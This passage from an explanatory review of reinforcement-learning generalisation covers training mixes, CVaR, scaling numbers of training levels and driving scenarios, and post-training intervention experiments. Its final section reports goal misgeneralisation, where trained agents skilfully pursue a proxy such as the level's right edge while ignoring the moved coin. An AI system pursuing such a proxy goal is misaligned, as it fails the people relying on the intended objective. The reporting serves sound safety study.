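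Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice at its realistic frequency, given what the agent has experienced so far. The agent trains on the reward and next state from this second simulator. SAMPLR's average return was 616 with the realistic amount of ice. When 40 per cent of sections were icy, its average was 195, compared with 75 for the curriculum that did not alter the amount of ice. An agent can practise on ice without learning to expect it everywhere, but the developer has to know how common ice is in reality.

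### A hidden speed limit

A car can usually choose from a range of speeds. Suppose each corner has a hidden limit $L$. The agent chooses a speed $v$ and earns $v$ if it is at most $L$, but crashes and earns −4 otherwise. If $L$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $a$ and $b$, a speed in that range earns on average

$$\frac{v(b-v) - 4(v-a)}{b-a}$$

The best speed is $(b-4)/2$, or $a$ if that is higher.

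| Limits in training | Best speed if $L$ is hidden | Chance of a crash | Average reward | Average reward if $L$ is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 26 | 24 | 0% | 24.0 | 25 |
| 10 to 30 | 13 | 15% | 10.5 | 20 |
| 15 to 35 | 15.5 | 2.5% | 15.0 | 25 |
| 24 to 60 | 28 | 11% | 24.4 | 42 |

An agent trained on corners with limits between 24 and 26 never crashes in training, but it crashes at every corner with a limit below 24. On corners with limits between 10 and 30, it would crash 70 per cent of the time and earn an average reward of 4.4. The agent trained on that wider range earns 10.5 there, but only 13 on the narrow range, which is 11 less than the first agent earns.

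The best speed is 24 when limits range from 24 to 26, but 15.5 when they range from 15 to 35. Both ranges have the same average, so a lower average limit cannot explain all of the slowdown. Wider training can also make an agent faster. Extending the range from 24–26 to 24–60 raises the best speed to 28, because the possible gain from higher limits makes some crashes worth risking.

Robotics researchers have reported the slowdown. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, and so act conservatively even on the standard robot. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that unnecessary randomisation could make a four-legged robot's policies conservative while adding little robustness. But Rajeswaran, Ghotra and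 colleagues (2016) found in *EPOpt* that training on a range of torso masses caused almost no loss of performance in a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The robot did well at every mass tested, whereas with policies trained on a single mass it fell over when the mass changed slightly.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, distinguish between overlapping and non-overlapping contexts, which could explain the difference. Contexts overlap if a single policy that has no memory and cannot observe the context can do well in all of them, which they say is typical of changes in mass or gravity. Contexts do not overlap if every such policy does substantially worse than the best in at least one of them, as when the same motor command pushes a robot forwards in one context and backwards in another. *Dynamics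 Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a circular target without knowing which of several circles it is. If the circles overlap, the agent can go to their intersection and lose little. If approaching one circle means moving away from another, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The hopping robot's masses probably overlapped in this sense, whereas corners with limits of 10 and 30 do not.

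### What changes when the agent can see the context

If the agent can see $L$, it drives at $L$ and most of the conflict disappears. An agent trained on limits from 10 to 30 then earns an average of 25 on corners with limits from 24 to 26, the same as a specialist. The model therefore predicts that making the context visible reduces the reward lost by training on a wide range, in this case from 11 to zero.

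*Contextualize Me* (2022) argues more generally that a policy is guaranteed to be optimal in every context only if it receives the context as an input. It also predicts that the loss from hiding the context will grow as the contexts become more varied. In the speed-limit example, hiding $L$ lowers the score by 1 point per corner when $L$ ranges from 24 to 26, and by about 9.5 when it ranges from 10 to 30.

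Jiang and colleagues explain why the training mix also matters less when the context is visible. If the agent's observations leave only one context possible, and that context appeared in training, the training shares don't affect the expected return of an action.

An imperfect cue also helps. Suppose the agent in the first example sees a damp patch at 90 per cent of slippery corners and 5 per cent of dry ones. If 10 per cent of corners are slippery, the probability that a corner is slippery is 0.67 when there is a patch and 0.012 when there isn't. The agent should slow down only when it sees a patch, which earns 0.84 on average, compared with 0.6 for always driving slowly. This policy is best for any share of slippery corners between about 0.2 and 26 per cent, so moderate errors in the training mix do no harm.

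Experiments support the prediction when contexts require different actions, but not in every task. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compared agents that could see the context with agents that could not, using the area under the reward curve during training. When a car had to climb a hill with engine power that could be positive or negative, seeing the power raised this score from about 1,700 to 1.1 million. When a four-legged robot's torso mass varied, seeing the mass lowered the score from about 57,600 to −20,700. A policy can ignore an extra input, so the lower score must come from how the network learned, which the calculation does not model.

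An agent that cannot see the context directly may be able to infer it. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) takes this approach because domain randomisation alone tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely. Benad and colleagues trained a network to infer the context from recent movements. On new contexts, their agent scored 58.1 per cent higher on average than domain randomisation, and 11.5 per cent higher than a standard agent that received the true context as an extra input.

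### Average, worst case and conditional value at risk

So far, the agent has maximised its average reward. Under a worst-case objective, it instead chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return, which *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) defines as the lowest expected reward over a set of environments. In the first example, the worst case is −10 for going fast and 0.6 for going slowly, so the agent goes slowly if the training mix includes any slippery corners, however rare.

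Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 100 per cent and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks. With 1 per cent slippery corners, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for going fast consist of 1 percentage point at −10 and 4 at 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{1 \times (-10) + 4 \times 1}{5} = -1.2$$

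Going slowly scores 0.6, so CVaR favours it even though going fast has a higher average score, 0.89. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small off-road car with a CVaR objective.

The calculation has to use exactly 5 per cent of the outcomes. The 5th-percentile reward is already 1, so taking every outcome at or below it would include all corners and give a result of 0.89. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) shows the same problem with financial losses, where the exact method gives a CVaR of 30 and the shortcut gives 20.

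CVaR can also be seen as a change in the training mix. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that it equals the ordinary expected value after an adversary has changed the transition probabilities as harmfully as a fixed budget allows. In a worked example with $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) raises the probability of a bad outcome from 0.1 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to 20. The share of slippery corners then rises from 1 to 20 per cent, and going fast earns $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, as before. Going fast is now the better choice only if fewer than about 0.18 per cent of corners are slippery, down from 3.6 per cent. A developer using CVaR doesn't need to know in advance which hazard matters, as they would when adding slippery corners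 by hand, because the adversary gives more weight to whichever outcomes most reduce the current policy's return.

With limits between 10 and 30, CVaR at 5 per cent lowers the best speed from 13 to 10. This prevents all crashes in that range and lowers the average score by only about 0.45 points per corner. In Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues' *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), training with CVaR gave better worst-case results than training for the average, and better average results than training for the worst case.

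The result also depends on whether CVaR treats a single corner or a whole race as one outcome. Over a race of 500 corners, each independently slippery with probability 0.01, good and bad luck largely cancel out. If a crash doesn't end the race, going fast then averages about 0.78 per corner in the worst 5 per cent of races, and CVaR again favours going fast. If instead 1 per cent of races are slippery at every corner, luck doesn't cancel out within a race, and the average for the worst 5 per cent is still −1.2 per corner.

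### Predictions, and what the calculation leaves out

An experiment could vary how often a hidden hazard appears in training while keeping everything else the same. An agent with only two speeds should switch abruptly near the threshold, while one that can choose any speed may change gradually. Raising the crash penalty should move the threshold by the amount the formula gives. Adding environments should slow the agent only if they make its current speed riskier, and adding faster corners could speed it up. Showing the agent the context should reduce both the loss from generality and the effect of the training mix. In the two-speed example, this information helps most at the threshold, where it adds about 0.39 points per corner.

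The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy for its mix, which real training may not do. When 5 per cent of corners are slippery, going slowly is better, but an agent has a 36 per cent chance of meeting none in its first 20 corners, so it may learn to go fast and take a long time to unlearn it. Objectives that focus on bad outcomes can also make early training unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues found this when they used only a small share of the worst episodes from the start, so they began with all episodes and narrowed the selection later.

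The calculation also leaves out exploration. In the first example, an agent that always drives slowly earns 0.6 on every corner, so it cannot infer the grip from its rewards. If training later moves to drier corners, the agent cannot discover that driving fast has become the better choice unless it sometimes tries it.

Finally, a network can misread a visible cue in a new environment. Suppose the agent estimates each corner's speed limit from a camera image, and the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere within 2 of the estimate. For limits in the ranges used here, the agent learns to drive 2 below its estimate and never crashes in training. If the range of error grows to 6 in either direction on an unfamiliar track, an agent that keeps the same margin crashes at one corner in three.

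## Experiments that vary the number of training environments

If an agent fails on new tracks because it trained on too few, training it on more should fix the problem. To test this, experimenters usually generate $N$ environments, train an agent only on those, and score it both on them and on other environments from the same generator. They then repeat this with an untrained agent and a larger $N$. Plotting the scores against $N$ gives a training curve and a test curve, and the distance between them is the generalisation gap.

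The training and test environments come from the same generator, so they differ only by chance. A gap between training and test scores that persists over several repeats therefore means that the agent has fitted its policy to the particular environments it trained in. The experimenter can also give every agent the same total amount of training, so that longer training cannot explain a better test score.

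Because the training and test environments come from the same generator, these experiments don't measure how an agent would perform outside the generator's range. The value of $N$ at which the two curves meet depends on the generator, the network and the training algorithm, so it can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), an early study with this design, used a platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin, the only reward, at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels had far more practice on each one than an agent with 16,000.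 Cobbe's team ran the experiment five times with new sets of levels, first with a small image-processing network and then with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
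| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both the small network and the deeper one solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network's gap in success rate between training and new levels fell to 1.8 percentage points with 4,000 training levels and 0.3 points with 16,000. The small network's gap was still 1.7 points with 16,000 levels. That was 31 points smaller than with 100 levels, but 10 of those points came from solving fewer of the training levels, so the gap alone would overstate the improvement on new levels.

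Adding more levels eventually helps very little. The deeper network failed on 2.2 per cent of new levels after training on 16,000 levels, and on 1.7 per cent after training on an unlimited supply. Most of the failures at 16,000 levels must therefore have some other cause, such as the network or the length of training.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation without adding levels. They fixed the training set at 500 levels and borrowed several techniques from supervised learning that discourage a network from memorising its training data:

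- L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network, noticeably reduced the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training, also reduced it, but by less. It worked best at 10 per cent, and the agents needed longer training.
- Data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, raised the score on new levels.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised it too.

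Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests they address similar causes. An even deeper and wider network also did better, though further increases in size helped progressively less.

Making the agent act more randomly in training helped more than any of these regularisation techniques. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones worked about as well as giving it a larger bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The CoinRun results fit two explanations. One, from Ghosh and colleagues' theory, is that a policy with some randomness is less likely to repeat the same mistake forever. The other is that random actions take the agent to more parts of each level, as in Weltevrede and colleagues' experiments.

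### Other games

The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise varies widely between games. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over platforms, an agent trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4. Both then rose to about 15.2 at 409,600 levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a natural curriculum, because its levels differ in difficulty and the agent is more likely to learn skills that work in many of them.

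The agent needed many more training levels to generalise to new mazes. It saw only the nearby cells and had to remember where it had been. It solved 68 per cent of new mazes after training on 1,000, and 93 per cent after training on 32,000. The gap between its performance on training mazes and new mazes disappeared only at 128,000 training mazes.

OpenAI later applied the same design to the 16 games of Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The standard test uses 200 training levels, few enough for agents to overfit, so better methods have room to show an improvement.

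### Ordinary and specialised algorithms

Using an algorithm designed for generalisation might reduce the number of training environments needed. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with versions that added one of two specialised methods, EPOpt or RL². EPOpt, developed by Rajeswaran and colleagues, trains on the episodes with the lowest returns. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts over several episodes, so it can work out which environment it is in and adapt.

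The tests used six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had a fixed version, a random version that drew features such as mass and motor power from a range around the standard values, and an extreme version with values outside that range. The hopping robot's torso density, for example, was 1,000 in the fixed version, 750 to 1,250 in the random version, and 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme version. Each agent trained either in one environment or in a new one every episode, so the comparison doesn't cover the numbers of environments in between.

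| Algorithm | Trained and tested on the fixed version | Trained and tested on the random version | Tested outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

These are average success rates over the six tasks. RL² needs a recurrent network, which has memory, while the other methods use a network without it. The last column combines three tests: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

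Packer and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. EPOpt with PPO, a specialised algorithm, had the highest success rate on the random version and also beat ordinary PPO outside the training range. It did better than PPO in the three tasks with continuous actions and worse in the other three.

The remaining specialised versions mostly failed to learn even the fixed task, so their low scores elsewhere are weak evidence about how well they generalise. They are therefore also weak evidence against the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, in which an agent with memory should have an advantage. Even without RL², PPO with a recurrent network succeeded only 26.5 per cent of the time on the fixed tasks, so part of the problem may be that such networks were hard to train. RL² with A2C clearly worked on only one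 task, keeping a pendulum upright, where it succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on the random version and 81.8 per cent outside the training range.

Random training was also not enough on some tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time when trained and tested on the fixed version, but only 39.7 per cent when trained and tested on the random version. That rate fell to 10.4 per cent when it was tested outside the training range.

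### Generated roads

In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) repeated the CoinRun experiment with simulated driving. Their simulator, PGDrive, builds a map from seven kinds of block: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and crossroads. It randomly picks a block and features such as its length or curvature, then joins the block to the existing road. If the new block would overlap the road, the program tries another, and after repeated failures it also removes the previous block. Other cars follow driving rules and have randomly chosen destinations.

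The agents were trained on sets of 1 to 1,000 maps, using either PPO or SAC, another standard algorithm. Agents trained on one map had a much higher success rate, the share of episodes in which the car reached its destination, on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose, while crashes and departures from the road became less common. With the larger sets, agents succeeded as often on new maps as on the training maps.

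The generalisation gap in PGDrive closed within 1,000 maps, whereas CoinRun needed at least several thousand levels. This may be partly because a PGDrive agent receives distance readings and directions to points along its route, while a CoinRun agent has to work out where the obstacles are from an image. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In a second PGDrive experiment, Li and colleagues scattered obstacles on the road and counted collisions without ending the episode. Agents trained on few maps had few collisions on those maps but many on new ones. A Lagrangian method, which raises the crash penalty when the average number of collisions in training is above a target and lowers it when the number is below, roughly halved collisions on new maps compared with a fixed penalty. Agents trained with this method on few maps still had more collisions on new maps than on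 the training maps, which makes sense because the method adjusts the penalty using only collisions on the training maps.

### From generated to recorded roads

PGDrive's successor, *MetaDrive*, can also import roads and traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) first repeated the experiment using only recorded scenarios, with up to 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. More training scenarios again improved the test success rate. With more than 100 training scenarios, it was slightly higher than the training success rate, probably because the team had selected the test scenarios by hand, while the training set still contained some noisy or invalid recordings.

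They then took agents trained on different numbers of generated maps and tested them on the recorded Waymo scenarios. Training on more generated maps had helped a lot on new generated maps, but it did not improve success on the recorded scenarios.

A third experiment kept the number of training scenarios at 100 and varied the share that came from recordings, from none to all. As the share rose, the agent did better on the recorded test scenarios, but its success rate in training fell, presumably because recorded scenarios are harder than generated ones. Replacing generated maps with recorded ones therefore improved driving on Waymo's roads, which adding more generated maps had not done.

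### Thousands of recorded scenarios

More recent studies use far more recordings. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nine-second traffic scenarios from Waymo's dataset. Each simulated car starts where a real car did and has to reach that car's final position without hitting anything or leaving the road. One policy controls all the cars, which is a form of self-play.

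With 10,000 or more training scenarios, there was no significant gap between performance on training and held-out scenarios. On 10,000 held-out scenarios, 99.81 per cent of cars reached their goal, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. The figures for training scenarios were 99.84, 0.38 and 0.26 per cent. These averages over scenarios somewhat overstate performance, because many cars start right next to their goals. Without those cars, the goal rate fell to 99.4 per cent, and the collision and off-road rates rose to 0.5 and 0.6 per cent.

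This closes the gap for new recordings from the same dataset. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a different dataset, after training them on Waymo's recordings, on another large dataset called nuPlan, or on both. An agent succeeded if it finished a scenario without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light.

| Training recordings | Success on Waymo | Success on nuPlan |
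|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Both | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The agent trained on Waymo did nearly 10 points worse when tested on nuPlan, and the agent trained on nuPlan did nearly 19 points worse when tested on Waymo. An agent trained on both datasets did about as well on each as the agent trained on that dataset alone.

Most of the new failures seem to involve traffic lights. The Waymo agent failed in 12.3 per cent of nuPlan scenarios. It collided in 1.9 per cent and left the road in 2.7 per cent, so red lights must account for at least the remaining 7.7 per cent. By the same calculation, the figure for the nuPlan agent on Waymo is at least 14.6 per cent. The agents may have misjudged when to stop, or the two datasets may represent signals differently, in which case part of the drop in performance would come from the data format rather than the driving.

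Testing a driving policy on a second dataset can change how the other cars behave as well as the roads. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) evaluates policies on 10,000 held-out Waymo maps and on two other datasets. The trained policy controls all 32 cars on the Waymo maps but only one car on the other datasets, where the rest replay their recorded movements and cannot react to it. A difference in scores between Waymo and the other datasets could therefore come from the new roads or from the other cars.

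### Rare failures

An agent can fail in uncommon situations even when the average gap has closed. In Cornelisse and colleagues' test, at least one car failed in about 9 per cent of scenarios, and usually only one did. Of the scenarios with the most collisions, 15 per cent were at roundabouts, which are uncommon in the dataset. Other difficult cases involved tight corners, car parks and crowded junctions.

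The team also edited 13 test scenarios to put each car's goal behind it. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars in the training data make a U-turn or reverse, and most of those that reverse are pulling out of a parking space. The goal rate fell from 100 per cent to 53.5 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent after another 15 minutes of training on the edited scenarios, but the agents were tested on the same 13 scenarios, so this does not show that they could turn round elsewhere.

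These results describe trained agents at one point on the curve, so they do not show whether rare failures fall as fast as the average when $N$ grows. Simple arithmetic suggests that they fall later. If one kind of junction appears in 1 of every 1,000 recordings, a training set of 100 recordings has a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples of it, while a set of 10,000 contains about ten. If the junction appears in only 1 of every 100,000 recordings, even a set of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples.

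A test set of 10,000 recordings is just as likely to miss that junction. The training and test curves can then meet even if the agent would crash there every time. Charraut and colleagues raise a related concern about driving benchmarks, which average over many easy scenarios and a few hard ones.

The agents still crash far more often than human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes. At an assumed average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that is one crash every 25 kilometres. They cite a human rate in San Francisco of one crash every 24,800 kilometres, about a thousand times the distance.

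A developer can search for hard recordings instead of adding recordings at random. *RAD* (2025) starts with 2,000 hours of human driving, selects 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision, and reconstructs them as simulated environments. It uses 3,968 for reinforcement learning and holds out 337 for testing. Selecting hard clips gives the agent more practice in dangerous situations but, like a curriculum, also changes the training mix. The test clips were selected in the same way, so the collision rate on them is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

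### Variety and sheer number

Adding environments from a generator usually adds variety too, so most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of variety. Li and colleagues tried to separate them in the driving simulator PGDrive by comparing an agent trained on 300 maps of one road block each with an agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each. Both agents had 300 blocks in total and learned to drive their own training maps. On new three-block maps, the agent trained on fewer but more complex maps did better.

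This shows that the larger number of maps was not enough, but the comparison also favours the second agent, whose training maps had the same structure as the test maps. The first agent had never practised driving from one kind of block to another. A test on one-block maps would help show how much of its disadvantage came from that lack of practice.

The same study found a benefit from varying traffic. An agent trained with traffic densities from 0 to 0.4 consistently did better than one trained at 0.1, even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had encountered in training. Generalisation can also improve without varying a feature. Agents trained only with a wheel friction of 0.6 generalised better than agents trained only with a friction of 1.0. The agents with less grip may have learned to leave larger margins, but the comparison does not show this directly.

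An experiment can also change the number and kind of training environments together. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) trains one policy on 300 recorded motorway scenarios and another on 3,000 synthetic ones, then tests each policy on both kinds. A difference between the two policies could come from the number of scenarios or from their source. The MetaDrive experiment that held the total at 100 avoids this problem.

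Training scenarios can change how an agent drives even when the initial policy is the same. In an example from *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), one initial policy was trained separately on three distributions of scenarios, and each resulting policy was tested on the same scenario. The policy trained in the most intense traffic, with the smallest safety margins, accepted a narrow gap and collided. The policy trained in the lightest traffic avoided the other car but then left the road. The third policy slowed down earlier and finished safely. The distributions differed in several features at once, so the example doesn't show which one mattered.

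Adding more training environments does not vary a feature that the generator keeps fixed. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that runs to the right can earn the same score on all two million levels. An experimenter has to move the coin to tell the two agents apart.

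## Experiments that change one feature after training

Moving the coin is an example of an intervention, in which the experimenter stops a trained agent's learning, changes one feature of its environment and compares its behaviour before and after. If the behaviour changes, the agent was responding to that feature or to something that changed with it. If the behaviour stays the same when the task requires something different, the agent was relying on something else.

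### How an intervention works

Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in the T-shaped maze, using a simulator that stores each episode's random seed so it can replay the episode exactly. The experimenter rewinds an episode to a chosen moment, changes one feature and lets the agent continue. The original and new runs are identical up to that moment, so any later difference comes from the change. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives the probability of each choice when the experimenter controls the feature.

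Finding the feature responsible for a failure can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong. In the maze, moving the pill showed that agent A was ignoring it, but not what A was using instead. To find that out, the team had to suspect the floor and change it separately. A's choice then followed the floor about 99 per cent of the time, while B's stayed close to chance.

Because the experimenter chooses the cases, interventions find failures that an average score hides. Another of Déletang and colleagues' agents learned to collect a reward that, during training, was always in the southern quarter of a square room. It succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time with the reward in the south. When the team moved the reward, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. A test with rewards spread evenly over the room would have given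 an average success rate of about 61 per cent, which shows that the agent often fails but not where.

An intervention can also show how an agent succeeds. In another maze, one of two tiles at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory still turned the correct way at least 97 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that it walked along a different wall for each tile as a reminder, so they pushed it to the opposite wall halfway down. Its success rate fell to 11 per cent for one tile and below 1 per cent for the other. An agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time after the same push.

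### Small changes to Amidar

The best-known early experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks trained from scratch on a single game, so their scores may not represent later agents. Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, so that they could edit its state directly (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies.

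Witty and colleagues trained an agent with an advanced version of DQN and then started a game with one of the 88 segments already filled in. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell to about a tenth.

They made five kinds of change. A changed game might simply offer less reward, so they also trained a new agent under each change. The table gives each new agent's score as a percentage of the original agent's score in the normal game.

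| Change before the game starts | Score of an agent trained with the change |
|---|---|
| One vertical segment added | 94% |
| Player starts at a random free position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

A high score is clearly still possible after the first four changes. The last figure is odd because removing enemies should make the game easier. Training may have failed in that condition, so a low score for the original agent there is weaker evidence of poor generalisation.

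The original agent did worst with filled segments and random starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. The network also overestimated the reward still to come, with the largest errors where the score fell most, so an operator watching those estimates would have had no warning.

The agent could never have encountered these starting positions in training, so they are unreachable in Weltevrede and colleagues' sense. Witty and colleagues also tested unusual but reachable positions by letting a person or another agent play the first part of the game. The network's estimates were more accurate for these positions than for the unreachable ones.

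Starting each training episode with 50 random actions was the most effective remedy. It almost doubled the reward under all five changes, which fits the later results with Explore-Go. Training for longer raised the score in the normal game but slightly reduced generalisation.

### Changes that make a game easier

An agent's score may fall after a change because the game has become harder. *HackAtari* (2024) avoids much of this problem by using modified Atari games, most of which are simpler than the originals. It modifies each game by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. PPO agents trained on the original games mostly scored lower on the modified ones, while most human scores rose.

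*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to several algorithms, 17 games and about 30 modifications. In one modification of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored significantly lower across the full set of modifications.

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. One modification removes this cue by keeping the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent, which leaves the ball just as visible. Agents that had relied on the cue did worse. Earlier researchers had mapped the image regions that influence an agent's decisions. These maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave the false impression that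 the agent was following the ball.

Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people on 15 games, with one modification per game. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the modified version for another 15. Unlike the agents, they kept up their scores on many modifications. The modified version always came last, so extra practice may have helped them.

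The agents whose scores fell least, by about 20 per cent, received a description of the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. Another agent, IMPALA, still scored above expert human players on average after its drop. An agent that relies on the wrong cues can therefore still play well after a large fall in score.

### Catastrophes in unseen gridworlds

An average score also combines harmless failures with dangerous ones. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted the two separately. After training, they changed the whole layout instead of one feature, but kept the same rules and dangers. Each environment was a five-by-five grid with one goal square, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 50 steps. They classed running out of time as an acceptable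 failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

Agents trained with DQN could be perfect on their training grids and still walk into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- An ensemble of nine separately trained networks averaged their estimates of each action's value. In one example, one of the networks would have walked into the lava on its own, but the average favoured a safe move.
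- A blocking classifier learned from recorded training steps to predict whether an action would lead straight into lava. If the predicted risk was too high, the agent had to try its next-best action, and the episode ended if no action passed.

Both changes reduced catastrophes significantly, but neither made the agent perfect. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker entered lava less often than ordinary DQN but also reached the goal less often, probably because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. A safety device can therefore make an agent more cautious than its learned policy alone would.

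Ensembles did not help significantly in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version with lava as the only hazard and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents by majority vote or by averaging gave at most a slight improvement, which appeared with 10 training levels. They suspect the reason is the delay between action and danger. In the gridworld, a bad move leads into lava on the next step, whereas in CoinRun the character lands in lava several steps after jumping and cannot change course in the air. They did not report testing the blocker in CoinRun, but it checks only for immediate danger, so it would miss a bad jump at take-off.

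Instead of preventing the catastrophe, the ensemble could call for help. Kenton and colleagues computed a warning score from the five agents' value estimates:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (a measure of disagreement), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The test used 1,000 new levels and measured how well the score separated steps that preceded a catastrophe from other steps.

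Disagreement improved the predictions most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less with 25 levels or when looking ten steps ahead. Ghosh and colleagues' theory would predict the smaller benefit with 25 levels if agents trained on more levels disagree less. The smaller benefit at ten steps is a practical problem because the character is already falling one step before it reaches the lava, so the most reliable warning comes too late to save it.

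### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found agents that remained skilful but went to the wrong place, whereas in other failures the agent often stopped doing anything useful. They trained a PPO agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

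The agent's success rate can look better than this description suggests, because the coin is often on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, and its agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for an agent that ignored the coin. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may come from avoiding hazards more skilfully rather than from attraction to the coin.

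When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often, and placing it at random in more levels reduced the error further. Varying only the obstacles had not helped, even across 100,000 levels.

Agents in other games behaved similarly. One trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Its training reward was correct but did not determine whether colour or shape should matter.

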